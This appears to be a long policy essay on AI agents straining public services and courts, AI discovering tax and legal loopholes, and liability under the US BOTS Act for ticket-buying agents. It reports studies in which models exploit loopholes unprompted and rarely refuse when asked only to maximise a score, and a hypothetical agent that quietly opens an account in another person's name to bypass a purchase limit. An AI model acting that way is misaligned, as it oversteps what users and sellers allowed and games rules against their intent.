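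Hurdles don't always have this effect. *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) reports an experiment that offered information or help applying to older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but didn't receive it. Those who enrolled because of the offer were healthier and had higher incomes than those who enrolled without it. So the paperwork had been holding back somewhat less needy people, although most of them were poor enough to qualify.

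An agent that handles the paperwork helps eligible people who couldn't get through the forms, but it also removes whatever useful screening the forms provided. People who can't use an agent still face the old hurdles, and may wait longer because more claims are ahead of theirs.

### What higher take-up costs

Suppose a government offers €1,000 a year to a million eligible people and 60% of them claim it, so the benefit costs €600 million a year. If agents raise the share who claim to 90%, the cost rises to €900 million, even though nobody has cheated and the rules haven't changed.

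If the government won't spend more than €600 million, it can pay the 900,000 claimants only about €667 each. Those who were already claiming lose a third of their benefit, and that money goes to new claimants with the same right to it. The government could also narrow the eligibility rules, so that some people lose the benefit entirely.

Some benefit budgets depend on many eligible people not claiming. Schmitz and colleagues note that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up rates, and that some governments knowingly tolerate or even maintain burdens that keep claims down. Agents could force such governments to choose openly between paying everyone who qualifies and changing the eligibility rules.

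### A search for surges in 12 countries

Schmitz and colleagues wanted to find out whether AI is already straining public services, so they used Google's Gemini models to search the web for signs of agentic flooding. The search covered 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from benefits and tax to public consultations. The researchers count ordinary chatbots with tools such as web search as agents.

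The models proposed 2,288 services. A service entered the dataset only if AI could plausibly make requests easier to submit, official statements or other good evidence showed a change in demand, and a government body or reputable outside source attributed that change to AI. Fewer than 4% qualified, which left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions.

Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the cases, and only outside sources, such as news outlets and professional journals, did so in the other 26. In 87% of cases, people mainly used AI to write sophisticated text easily and handled the rest of the process themselves. The researchers found no sign yet of more advanced uses, such as agents navigating government websites on their own. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%.

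The method may overstate the importance of text. An official can recognise a chatbot's prose in a 30-page complaint, but a short online form looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in. The dataset could therefore miss the surges that agents, rather than chatbots, are most likely to cause.

Schmitz and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. They collected only positive cases, and just 25 of the 84 include yearly figures. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. They also say that errors by the language models may remain, although a human reviewer checked every case.

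They argue that anyone who doubts AI's role has to explain why so many bodies in different countries independently made the same mistake. But these judgments may not be independent, because officials everywhere read similar news about AI, and an office with a backlog may prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own decisions. UK employment tribunals show how weak the evidence for blaming AI can be. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports judges' warnings that AI is increasing the volume and complexity of submissions. But according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026), judges describe the evidence for AI's possible effect on complexity as anecdotal.

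### The German social courts

Germany's social courts are one of the more serious cases in the dataset. They hear disputes over pensions, health insurance, disability support and basic income, and claimants pay no court fees and don't need a lawyer. Schmitz and colleagues write that caseloads at some of these courts rose 55% in 2025, which the courts attribute largely to AI.

That figure seems to describe only part of the caseload. *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), a statement by the judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, reports a 55% rise in urgent applications in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. People file these when they can't wait for a full case, for example because they have no money for rent. Ordinary suits in the state rose by only 9.3%, to 66,308, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026).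 That is still below the 2018 total of 89,384.

The national pattern is similar. Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) cites a survey by a judges' journal in which ordinary suits rose by 10% in 2025 and urgent applications by 47%. Before that, yearly filings at social courts had fallen by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024, according to VdK (2026), a German welfare association.

Courts don't count AI-written briefs, so nobody knows how much of the rise is due to AI. In Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the court's president writes that much points to AI as a major cause of the jump in urgent cases. The president of the Federal Social Court warns in an interview with Rath (2026), *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, that such cases could bring the courts to a standstill. But the federal government told the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, that it had no concrete findings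 on a current increase in AI-written briefs.

The most detailed account is Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), which covers the social courts in the German state of Hesse. Filings there rose by almost 20% in 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were 46% higher than a year earlier. The court's president attributes the increase mainly to a weak economy and the cost of living, and expects welfare reforms to increase filings further. According to the report, the main effect of AI is that each case takes more work. Claimants submit very long briefs with invented facts and faulty references, and judges have to read and check all of it. When a judge asks a question, the reply is often another long AI-written brief that doesn't fully answer it.

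Basic-income cases in Hesse rose by 42% in 2025 and pension cases by 9%, while accident insurance cases did not rise. Either hardship or AI use could explain this pattern. Few lawyers take basic-income cases because they pay so little, and the Hesse court thinks this is one reason those claimants use AI especially often.

*Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) gives a better clue in its 2026 figures on disputes with jobcentres, the offices that pay basic income. From January to July, formal objections to jobcentre decisions rose by 31%, suits by 19% and urgent applications by 125%. The welfare groups that publicised these figures blame poverty and harsh decisions. Those causes could explain why more people object, but they don't so easily explain why urgent applications rose four times as fast.

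Bad advice from chatbots could account for some of the gap. According to the Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, chatbots sometimes tell people to file an urgent application in court before they have asked the jobcentre for the benefit. They also often fail to mention that people must register as unemployed before receiving unemployment benefit. These claimants lose time they can't spare, and the court has to deal with an application that should not have reached it.

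So far the courts are coping. In Duisburg, the average case took 13.65 months in 2025, down from 14.8 the year before. In Hesse, urgent cases got slightly faster while ordinary suits slowed from 20 months to 20.7. A larger surge would probably delay ordinary suits first, since judges have to give priority to urgent applications.

### Is "gaming" the right word?

Many people who challenge a jobcentre's decision turn out to be right. Sell reports that about a third of the suits completed in 2025, and between a quarter and a third of the objections, led the jobcentre to correct its decision at least partly. Of the successful objections, 51% succeeded because of an error or omission by the office. Someone who gets such a mistake corrected is claiming what they are owed, even if an AI agent wrote the letter.

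Counting only the cases that judges decide makes success rates look lower. In Hesse, claimants won at least partly in 16% of those suits, but judges decided only 22% of all suits. Many of the others ended with a settlement, a concession by the office or a withdrawal. Medienservice Sachsen reports that offices in Saxony conceded 1,403 suits in 2025 and settled 576, while claimants withdrew 5,643. Claimants probably withdrew some of those suits because they were hopeless, and may have withdrawn others after the office quietly corrected its decision.

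If AI were producing mostly baseless suits, the success rate should eventually fall. Results from 2025 are too early to test this. Suits often take more than a year, so many that ended in 2025 began before the surge.

The Hessisches Landessozialgericht describes claimants who trust an AI's legal assessment more than the court's. These claimants waste judges' time, but they appear to believe what they have sent, so losing in court doesn't mean they were gaming the system either.

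The dataset does contain fraud. In Brazil, people tried to get temporary disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates, and the government responded with better tools for detecting them. Schmitz and colleagues classify this as a rise in the complexity of claims, not in their number. People forged certificates long before AI, and an office that confirms each certificate with the doctor named on it can catch a fake however it was made.

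Some organised campaigns can fairly be called gaming. In the United States, activists have challenged other people's voter registrations in bulk. In the Netherlands, firms made money by objecting to official property valuations on homeowners' behalf, so they had a reason to object whether or not the homeowner cared much about the valuation. A reform later stopped them from collecting fees on certain types of request.

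Schmitz and colleagues conclude that most of their cases involve ordinary users acting in good faith. "Claiming" or "appealing" describes what these people do more accurately than "gaming". It is unknown how many of them shape their claims, because an official reading a persuasive application can't tell whether an agent has clarified the applicant's situation or exaggerated it.

### What governments can do, and who bears the cost

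Governments have responded explicitly to AI in 56% of the cases. They made requests harder to submit in 14 cases, made small changes to the service in 13, and introduced their own AI tools in 21.

Schmitz and colleagues expect fees, limits and similar hurdles to stop most surges, because they have worked before and an office can introduce them quickly. But these hurdles mostly deter poorer and less digitally skilled people. Hiring staff or redesigning a service avoids this, but takes too long once a surge has begun. The researchers therefore worry that unprepared governments will choose hurdles by default.

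Germany may soon charge claimants a fee to limit AI-written urgent applications. In November 2026, the justice ministers of the German states called for measures against such applications, possibly including a "protective fee", taz reports. Schebitz (2026), in *Justizministerkonferenz 2026*, describes the fee as a contribution paid by claimants. Saxony's justice minister was already considering a fee after courts received suits of up to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026).

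The Hesse court also wants to reconsider free access, because claimants currently risk nothing by bringing a hopeless case. It notes that other German courts charge fees and give legal aid to people who can't pay. But the steepest rise is in basic-income cases, and nearly everyone who brings one is poor. A fee would deter few of them if legal aid covered it, and the court would also have to process their requests for aid. Without aid, some would have to give up valid claims. Charging a fee only for AI-written applications would also require courts to prove who used AI.

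Britain tried charging fees in a similar setting. From 2013, taking a case to an employment tribunal cost up to £1,200, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. In *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the UK Supreme Court ruled the fees unlawful because they prevented access to justice. It noted that a smaller proportion of claims succeeded after the fees came in, so the fees can't have deterred mainly weak claims.

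The Australian government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. Schmitz and colleagues list the return of these fees among responses that appear effective, but the government has only considered them, so this example isn't evidence that they work. A journalist with one serious question would also have to pay, not just someone who sends hundreds of requests.

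Limits can be more precise. Beck-aktuell's *Mein Justizpostfach* (2026) reports that a man in Berlin sent more than 180,000 pages through the justice system's secure online mailbox before a court stopped him. Stopping one extreme user doesn't burden anyone else. A page limit for everyone would reduce how much courts have to read, which a fee per case doesn't do. But it would be hard on people with complicated lives and no lawyer, though some of them could ask an agent to shorten the brief.

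Identity checks let an office enforce a limit per person and fill in details it already holds. Schmitz and colleagues recommend building digital identity into the services most at risk. The checks would make claiming harder for people without the right documents or a smartphone, and they would not stop a real person from sending one very long claim.

Simpler forms put most of the burden on the government. A form with short, specific questions is easier to complete and process, and it prevents applicants from submitting a 300-page argument. But applicants with unusual circumstances may have nowhere to explain them. The judges' association proposes assisted online filing, which could catch mistakes such as going to court before applying for the benefit. A court in Frankfurt already lets people dictate their claims to staff by video. *When AI floods government services* (2026), from the Dutch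 research institute TNO, also argues for redesigning services to cope with the extra demand.

With automatic payment, the government uses its own records to pay people who qualify, so there is no application for an agent to write. This suits a child benefit that depends on a birth record, but not a disability benefit that depends on how far someone can walk. Automatic payment also costs taxpayers more because take-up approaches 100%. In the earlier example, the cost would rise from €600 million to €1 billion.

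Governments can also use AI to process claims. The Hesse court would like software to condense long briefs and check their legal references, leaving the decisions to judges. But in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs say that an automated tool meant to speed up claims makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. Each wrong denial gives a veteran a reason to appeal, so a faster tool that makes more mistakes could leave an office with more work. German jobcentres could reduce their caseload by making fewer errors, since their errors account for about half of successful objections.

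## Can agents find loopholes that people have missed?

Most people who use AI to claim benefits seem to want what the rules intend them to have, but a loophole gives people something the rule-makers never intended. Estonia's parliament created one by accident in December 2025, when it voted to lower the tax on online gambling in steps. Legislators meant the tax to cover games of chance as well as games of skill, but the amended law mentioned only "skill games", so online casinos owed nothing from 1 January 2026. According to one legislator's account in ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*, a comment from the finance ministry introduced the words, a correction removed them, and a later version of the bill brought them back.

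Some loopholes come from combining rules that each make sense alone. *Shelter Check* (Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, 2022) describes one from the United States. Congress had exempted certain export companies from tax on their commissions. In 1997, more than two decades later, it created Roth accounts, retirement accounts that grow tax-free. Some business owners then put export companies in their Roth accounts and had their businesses pay those companies commissions. The businesses deducted the payments, and nobody paid tax on receiving them.

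People miss such combinations because there are so many to check. Van Durme and colleagues calculate that if tax law consisted of 100,000 provisions and rulings, there would be almost five billion pairs. A lawyer who spent one minute on each pair, day and night, would need about 9,500 years. Checking them all with software at a tenth of a cent per pair would cost $5 million, which a large accounting firm could afford.

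Many loopholes do little harm because few people know about them or bother to use them. Suppose a shop gives customers a $10 voucher with each large order and doesn't cancel the voucher when they return the goods. If one in a thousand of its million customers exploits this, the shop loses $10,000, and fixing its software may cost more than that. If agents do it for a fifth of the customers, the shop loses $2 million.

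### Schneier's forecast

The security expert Bruce Schneier predicted in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) that AI would find and exploit loopholes faster than governments could close them. He compares loopholes to software bugs. People need expertise, time and luck to find a loophole, but an AI system could read every country's tax code and might find dozens or thousands of new ones. Legislatures can take years to close one. Schneier expected the rich and powerful to benefit most, because they would control the software.

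Schneier also expected ambiguity to hold AI back for a while. An AI system would need a clear goal, feedback on its progress, and the rules in a form that a computer could process. He therefore thought AI would find loopholes in financial markets first, and that tax lawyers would have plenty of work for the foreseeable future.

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) took the route Schneier had in mind. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, they built a prototype in which simulated taxpayers try out different actions under tax rules that people have translated into code. Unusually profitable sequences of actions may point to a loophole. Translating law into code takes a lot of effort, but language models can work directly from the text, so ambiguity is less of an obstacle than Schneier expected.

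The predicted flood has been slower to appear. In November 2025, more than four years after the forecast, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme presented what they believed was the first publicly disclosed tax strategy from a language model (*ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*). Tax advisers keep their best ideas secret, so there may have been others.

### Inventing a tax scheme

The strategy came from an experiment that the same researchers report in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025). They collected 36 known American tax schemes, mostly from the tax authority's public list of abusive transactions. For each scheme, they gave two models the client's situation, the goal and the relevant law, and asked for a complete plan. A tax expert judged that OpenAI's o1-preview produced a working plan in 11 of the 36 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in seven.

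One of o1-preview's plans appeared to be new. An investment fund makes two opposite bets, so one gains exactly what the other loses. Suppose one bet gains $1,000, the other loses $1,000, and the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund. The fund sells the losing bet first, and the taxpayer records a $900 loss. Other investors then put in money until the taxpayer's share falls to 10%. When the fund sells the winning bet later that year, the taxpayer records a gain of only $100. The taxpayer now has a net loss of $800 to deduct, although the fund broke even on the bets.

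The expert gave this plan the top grade, but Blair-Stanek and colleagues later wrote that it would probably lose in court and that taxpayers would likely have to report it to the tax authority. They still call it a "wake-up call". A scheme that would fail in court can save money if nobody audits the taxpayer.

Models were worse at recognising bad plans. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each known scheme so that the scheme no longer worked, then asked newer models whether the altered scheme was at least legally arguable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the 36 broken schemes and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. The models' grades for complete plans also agreed poorly with the expert's.

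An expert therefore still had to pick out the plans that worked. Working out the details of each known scheme took at least nine hours of expert time, and many American tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour. An accounting firm can afford to discard dozens of bad plans to find one good one, because it can sell that one to many clients, but a household hoping to save $500 can't. Refund policies and loyalty schemes are more vulnerable, since an agent can often test an idea by trying it and seeing whether the shop pays.

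### Finding flaws in legislation

*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) tests a related skill. In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A legal zero-day is an undiscovered flaw in the law that would cause serious disruption at once and take weeks or months to fix. The paper's main example is from Australia, whose constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017, it emerged that several members held a second citizenship, often without knowing it. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

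For the test, lawyers planted a serious flaw in each of several real statutes, for example by slightly narrowing a definition that later sections depended on. Six models then read shortened versions of the original and altered texts and looked for problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding the planted flaw 10% of the time, but the margin of error was larger than that score.

Models did much better on Estonia's gambling law. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, gave Claude and Gemini the old law and the amendment and asked whether there were any inconsistencies. Both found the error immediately, according to *From Slip-Up to Solution*. But Ilves already knew there was an error and gave the models the two texts that contained it. The wording of the question can matter too. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*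 (2025), GPT-4o caught an inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three ways of prompting.

The tax and zero-day scores come from models released in 2024 and the first half of 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Exploiting loopholes without being asked

AI models can exploit loopholes without being asked to. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many of their gold rings or other objects as possible but to comply with users' requests. A user then asked for "some" of the objects. In 318 of 480 trials, Llama 3.1 70B handed over only one, although it could correctly predict that the user wanted more than one. Other models, including those in the Qwen family, usually gave more than one.

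Choi and colleagues also tested ambiguous tax rules, such as one that applies to people who live in Texas and are married or have donated to charity. Whether it covers an unmarried donor in New York depends on how the conditions are grouped. The larger models tended to choose whichever reading meant less tax. But many judged that the government would also prefer the client to pay less, sometimes because lower rates might help the economy, so they may not have been treating the ambiguity as a loophole. In a card game with the same kind of ambiguity, the models recognised that their opponent wanted them to score less. The stronger ones still tended to choose the reading that favoured them, but far from always.

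The largest test, reported in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), simulated 32 sets of real rules, including airline ticket terms and credit card offers, as they stood before amendments closed known loopholes. The researchers trained a small open model by rewarding plans that scored well under the rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Its plans exploited 61% of those known loopholes.

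Training added less than this suggests. The same model found 54% without any extra training when it produced as many plans. The untrained model did better on rules invented for fictional worlds, with 61% against the trained model's 52%. The models' original training data may also have covered the real loopholes, which are public knowledge.

The scoring was generous in places, too. In the airline case, one plan received credit for nine of ten known loopholes. It included hidden-city ticketing, in which a traveller buys a cheap ticket with a connection and leaves at the connecting airport. But it also earned credit for advising travellers to compare fuel surcharges, which any careful shopper might do.

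The finding about refusals matters more for everyday agents. The model often refused when Liu and colleagues asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when they asked it to maximise a score under the same rules. When asked to review its own plans, it recognised only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. A request like "Find me the cheapest way to fly to Chicago" resembles the request for a high score, and nothing in its wording would prompt a refusal.

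### Looking to purpose and requiring disclosure

Courts and tax authorities can defeat a loophole that nobody foresaw if the law lets them look beyond its wording. Under the doctrine of substance over form, American judges decide how to tax a transaction by what it does rather than what its paperwork describes. Britain's general anti-abuse rule, introduced in the Finance Act 2013, lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of arrangements that nobody could reasonably consider a reasonable course of action.

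Such rules work less well when the legislature deliberately allowed each part of a scheme. The US tax authority challenged the combination of Roth accounts and export companies, but an appeals court upheld the arrangement because Congress had enacted both tax breaks. Officials also have to find and argue each case, which is practical for a few schemes worth millions but not for a million people who each save $200. Broader rules would catch more schemes but would also make honest taxpayers less sure what they owe.

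Disclosure rules help officials find schemes. In the United States, taxpayers must report certain transactions, including ones that an adviser asked them to keep confidential. Van Durme and colleagues proposed also requiring reports of strategies that taxpayers or advisers discover with AI tools unavailable to the public. They wanted to cover large firms with private software but exempt anyone who used an ordinary research tool. But o1-preview was available to the public, so their proposal wouldn't have covered the new scheme it produced three years later. Dropping the exemption would fix that, but officials could then receive too many reports about ordinary tax advice.

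### Testing laws before they pass

Lawmakers could run the same search before a bill takes effect, as Schneier recommends, along with Van Durme and colleagues. This would take much less work than searching all existing law for loopholes. Comparing one new provision with 100,000 old ones means checking 100,000 pairs, about 1/50,000 of the number needed to compare all the old ones with each other. Any loopholes in the older law could still be exploited in the meantime.

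After the gambling error, Ilves spent three or four hours building a tool that checks every draft bill in the Estonian parliament. A member of parliament, Aivar Kokk, had already discovered the error, according to SBC News' *Estonia inadvertently abolishes online casino tax* (2026), though Tech Policy Press' *Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation* credits a tool like this with flagging it. Officials have told Ilves that they used the tool to correct new mistakes. But it reads only the draft bills, so it would miss a loophole that depends on an older law. Ilves also admits that some of its "high risk" warnings are pedantic.

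False alarms take up experts' time, but Van Durme and colleagues think missed loopholes are worse, because lawyers are better at rejecting a bad scheme than at imagining a new one. AI can also add errors to bills. Lawyers for the US Congress spend more time correcting AI-written drafts than they would spend writing them from scratch, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Legislative Drafts Overwhelm US Congressional Lawyers* (2026).

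### Does exposing a loophole get it closed?

Estonia shows that exposing a loophole can get it closed. Kokk's discovery became public in mid-January, parliament voted to restore the tax in February, and the change took effect on 1 March, according to SBC News' *Estonia adopts rapid-fire changes to fix iGaming tax loophole* (2026). But the fix didn't apply to January and February, when the state was losing around €2 million a month. Casinos voluntarily paid about €1.9 million for the two months, according to ERR News' *Estonia's online gambling tax cut fails to lure new operators*, but a government can't count on a million anonymous taxpayers to do the same.

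Almost everyone in Estonia agreed that the exemption was a mistake, but agreement doesn't guarantee a quick fix. Schneier cites a mistake in a 2017 US tax law that left bereaved military families with surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Congress didn't correct it until December 2019. Powerful beneficiaries of a loophole can also lobby to keep it. And if a loophole is publicized while it is still open, more people learn how to use it, so Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their schemes to researchers at the tax authority and published only five.

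A fix may also leave a similar loophole open. Liu and colleagues banned each loophole as their model found it, and with five sets of rules they did this for 100 rounds. The model kept finding new loopholes, often by satisfying the wording of a ban while using the same underlying trick. But in four of the five sets, its scores peaked early and then declined, so closing loopholes seems to have reduced what the model could gain.

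### Finding, advising and acting

These tests mostly measure whether a model can find or describe a loophole. Finding one does no damage by itself, and a tax authority can use the discovery to close the loophole. Advice spreads the knowledge, but users still have to decide to act, collect the documents and file the claim, and many don't. Much of this advice is also harmless, such as telling a family that it can combine two discounts.

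Marketing can bring far more people to a loophole. In Bloomberg Government's *A High-Tech Traffic Cop at the IRS Can Catch Tax Shelter Abusers* (2026), a former head of the US tax authority recalls how promoters seized on a pandemic tax credit for small businesses that had avoided layoffs. Those promoters had to find and persuade customers, whereas an agent service already has customers and may also have their records and permission to file.

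Suppose a tax loophole is worth $200 per person. An adviser who tells 1,000 clients about it over a year costs the government $200,000. A service that claims it automatically for a million users could cost $200 million within a week. The model has to find the loophole only once, so a low success rate in tests offers little protection if someone can recognise the plan that works. Estonia took about a month to pass its correction, even with almost no opposition, while a shop that notices its voucher mistake can change the terms the same afternoon.

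## What does the law already forbid, and what does it leave open?

The United States has no general federal law on buying with bots or AI agents. The BOTS Act covers event tickets, and a few states have laws on restaurant reservations. Legislators wrote these laws with professional resellers in mind, so it is often unclear how they apply to an ordinary person's agent.

### What the BOTS Act prohibits

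The Act applies to public concerts, plays, sports and similar scheduled events at venues that hold more than 200 people. The U.S. Congress defined a ticket to include the right to buy one later, so a presale code can count as a ticket.

The Act's ban on circumvention covers only technical controls that enforce posted purchase limits or posted rules about the order of purchase. A buyer can therefore break a site's written rule without violating the Act if no technology enforces that rule. Getting around a control that exists only to reduce traffic isn't a violation either.

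It is also unlawful to sell a ticket obtained by circumvention if the seller took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. The Act does not otherwise restrict resale, so someone who properly buys an $80 ticket may sell it for $800.

The word "bot" appears only in the Act's name. Key Investment Group, the broker that the FTC accuses of reselling Eras Tour tickets, argued that the Act therefore doesn't apply to people who buy without bots. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rejected that argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026). It held that the Act covers "any person" and noted that people working together can do the same harm as bots. Two senators, one of whom drafted the Act, had filed a brief supporting this reading. A person who uses an AI agent is still a person, so the Act should apply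 equally to buyers who use scripts, AI agents or hired students.

### Four people buy tickets

Suppose an arena posts a limit of four tickets per person and puts buyers in an online queue.

If a student's agent waits in the queue and buys two tickets, it hasn't bypassed any control, so the Act doesn't apply. This is true even if the agent reloaded the page every second before the sale and the student later resells both tickets at a profit. But if the arena's terms ban agents, the student has broken a contract, and the arena can cancel the tickets.

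A nurse's agent might solve a test meant to keep machines out, then buy two tickets. That is within the limit, but the Act also protects the order of purchase. If the test stops machines from taking places in the queue, solving it is probably circumvention, although the Act doesn't define that word. The Justice Department's allegations in the 2021 cases included fooling such tests, but the cases ended in agreed orders without a ruling on the point. The nurse could argue that the agent passed the test rather than circumvented it, but that would be hard to maintain if the agent had ticked a box confirming that it was human. The Act has no exemption for people who buy only a few tickets or plan to use them.

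A father wants 16 tickets for a family party and buys four on his own account and four on each of three relatives' accounts. If each relative had decided to buy four, nobody would have exceeded the limit, but the father made all the purchases himself. In the Elite Events case, the FTC objected to accounts in the names of the company's real employees as well as invented people. The FTC also listed the controls that ticket sellers use, such as checking that each account has its own payment card, phone number and internet address. The father would be more likely to violate the Act if he had to disguise his internet address than if he simply logged in with his relatives' permission. Key Investment Group allegedly used friends' and relatives' accounts along with thousands of fictitious names, and the court hasn't decided whether using borrowed accounts alone would violate the Act.

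A broker who has agents buy 4,000 tickets through 1,000 accounts and then resells them breaks both parts of the Act if the accounts get around the seller's controls. Another broker who buys some of those tickets for resale also breaks the Act if they should have known about the scheme from the circumstances, for example because one person was offering 40 tickets to a show with a limit of four. But a broker may lawfully buy tickets from 1,000 fans who each kept to the limit.

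### Ten years of enforcement

Only the FTC and state officials can sue under the Act, so a fan who loses a ticket to a bot can't. State attorneys general can seek compensation for residents, but not from a company that the FTC is already suing for the same violation. The FTC can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

The 2021 cases led to penalties of $31 million, but the defendants had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford more. The FTC's orders also barred them from using bots to buy tickets. Similarly, the 2026 settlement with Elite Events set a penalty of $10.7 million, of which the company and its owners have to pay only $300,000 unless they lied about their finances. The settlement also bars them from paying for tickets with a card in anyone else's name, which would make it difficult to run hundreds of accounts.

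The full penalty comes to about $123 for each ticket Elite Events allegedly bought for events where it exceeded the limit. Its alleged profit was about $40 a ticket, so the full penalty would deter a broker who expected at least a one-in-three chance of having to pay it. The $300,000 comes to about $3.50 a ticket, which wouldn't deter anyone even if the government caught every broker. The ban on future violations may be a greater deterrent, because it threatens the whole business.

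The case against Key Investment Group is still at an early stage. The judge took the FTC's allegations as true to decide whether the case could proceed, so the April ruling doesn't establish that the company broke the law. In June 2026 the judge dismissed a separate suit that the brokers had brought against the FTC, because they can make the same constitutional arguments in the FTC's case (Koenig, 2026, *BOTS Act Judge Reverses, Tosses Challenge To FTC Case*).

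One of the company's defences is that Ticketmaster condoned its purchases. The FTC's figures for a 2023 Bruce Springsteen concert give this some support. The agency alleges that 277 accounts bought 1,530 tickets, an average of 5.5 each when the limit was four, so some individual accounts must have exceeded the limit. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland ruled that the Act's applicability "does not depend on how vigorously a ticket issuer enforces its policies", but left open whether Ticketmaster had condoned the purchases.

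Ticketmaster is also a defendant. It argued that it couldn't be liable for what brokers did, but in September 2026 a federal judge in Los Angeles refused to dismiss the FTC's case (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). Live Nation had claimed that the Key Investment Group ruling supported its defence (Music Business Worldwide, *Live Nation says court ruling against ticket broker supports the company’s bid*). The FTC and seven states argue that the Act makes Ticketmaster responsible when it takes part in reselling tickets that brokers obtained by circumvention. In November they asked the judge to reject 10 of the company's 12 defences. The FTC has proposed a trial in April 2028, and Live Nation has proposed October 2028 (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation Legal Tracker*).

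All of these defendants are brokers or ticket companies, as is REPS. Prosecutors have little reason to spend years pursuing a nurse who bought two tickets, so a fan whose agent gets past a bot check is more likely to lose the tickets and the account than to face a federal penalty.

### Who is liable when the agent chose the method?

Suppose a fan tells an agent, "Get six of us into the show on Saturday," but the limit is four tickets. The agent buys four on the fan's account, opens another account in the name of the fan's brother and buys two more. The fan learns about the second account only when the tickets arrive.

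American courts can't penalise an AI agent, because software isn't a legal person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, when a fan's agent opens a second account, the fan has opened it. The view makes sense for a script, which does what its user set it up to do. It is less convincing when the user asked for a result and the software chose an unlawful way to get it.

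The fan's lack of knowledge matters mainly for the penalty. The BOTS Act doesn't say that a person has to intend to circumvent a control, but the FTC can collect civil penalties only from someone who knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the conduct was unlawful. Key Investment Group argued that it couldn't have known because it didn't use bots, and the judge rejected that argument. A fan who had no idea that a second account existed has a better argument, though it would be weaker if the agent had reported "Limit reached, opening another account" than if it had reported nothing. A fan who gives the same instruction again after discovering the second account could hardly claim ignorance.

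The company that runs the agent may also be liable. Its servers opened the account and got past the limit, and it can see how its agents behave across thousands of sales. A customer who hires a courier isn't usually responsible if the courier speeds, and an agent service resembles a courier when the user sets only the goal. The company would probably argue that it supplies a general tool, like a web browser, and that its customers decide how to use it. That argument is stronger for an agent that asks the user before every purchase than for one that buys without asking.

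The developer of the underlying language model is further removed, especially if another company built the agent. The BOTS Act prohibits circumventing controls and selling the resulting tickets, but it doesn't expressly prohibit supplying the tools. US copyright law, by contrast, bans trafficking in certain tools for breaking copy protection. The BOTS Act does have an exception for security researchers who "create or use" software, which suggests that Congress thought creating such software might otherwise be unlawful, but this is weak support for suing the developer of a general-purpose model. A victory over Ticketmaster wouldn't help much either if it rested on the resale rule, since model developers don't sell tickets.

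Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among them. Ticket sellers can also try other laws, such as those on unauthorised computer access, which Amazon used to sue Perplexity over its shopping agent.

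A regulator that had to choose between the fan and the company running the agent would have good reasons to pursue the company. One order against the company could change how the agent acts in every sale, while a penalty against one fan would affect only that fan's account. The company also has the records needed to show why the agent opened a second account.

### New York's reservation law

New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act regulates businesses rather than diners. FindLaw's *Unauthorized restaurant reservations* reproduces the law as it stood in January 2026. The Act covers any website, app or other internet service that "offers or arranges for" restaurant reservations and doesn't belong to the restaurant's owner. Such a service may not "list, advertise, promote, or sell" a restaurant's reservations without a written agreement with the restaurant. Authorised booking sites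 such as Resy and OpenTable are exempt.

Governor Kathy Hochul said that the law would give "everyone a chance to get a seat", Spectrum News 13 (2024) reported. The law more directly protects a restaurant's right to decide who sells its tables. Dorsia, an app on which diners get tables by committing to a minimum spend, remains legal because it has agreements with the restaurants. At The Corner Store in Manhattan, each guest must commit to spending at least $250 on some days, according to Columbia News Service. That money goes to the restaurant, but a diner with little money is no more likely to eat there than if a scalper were selling the table.

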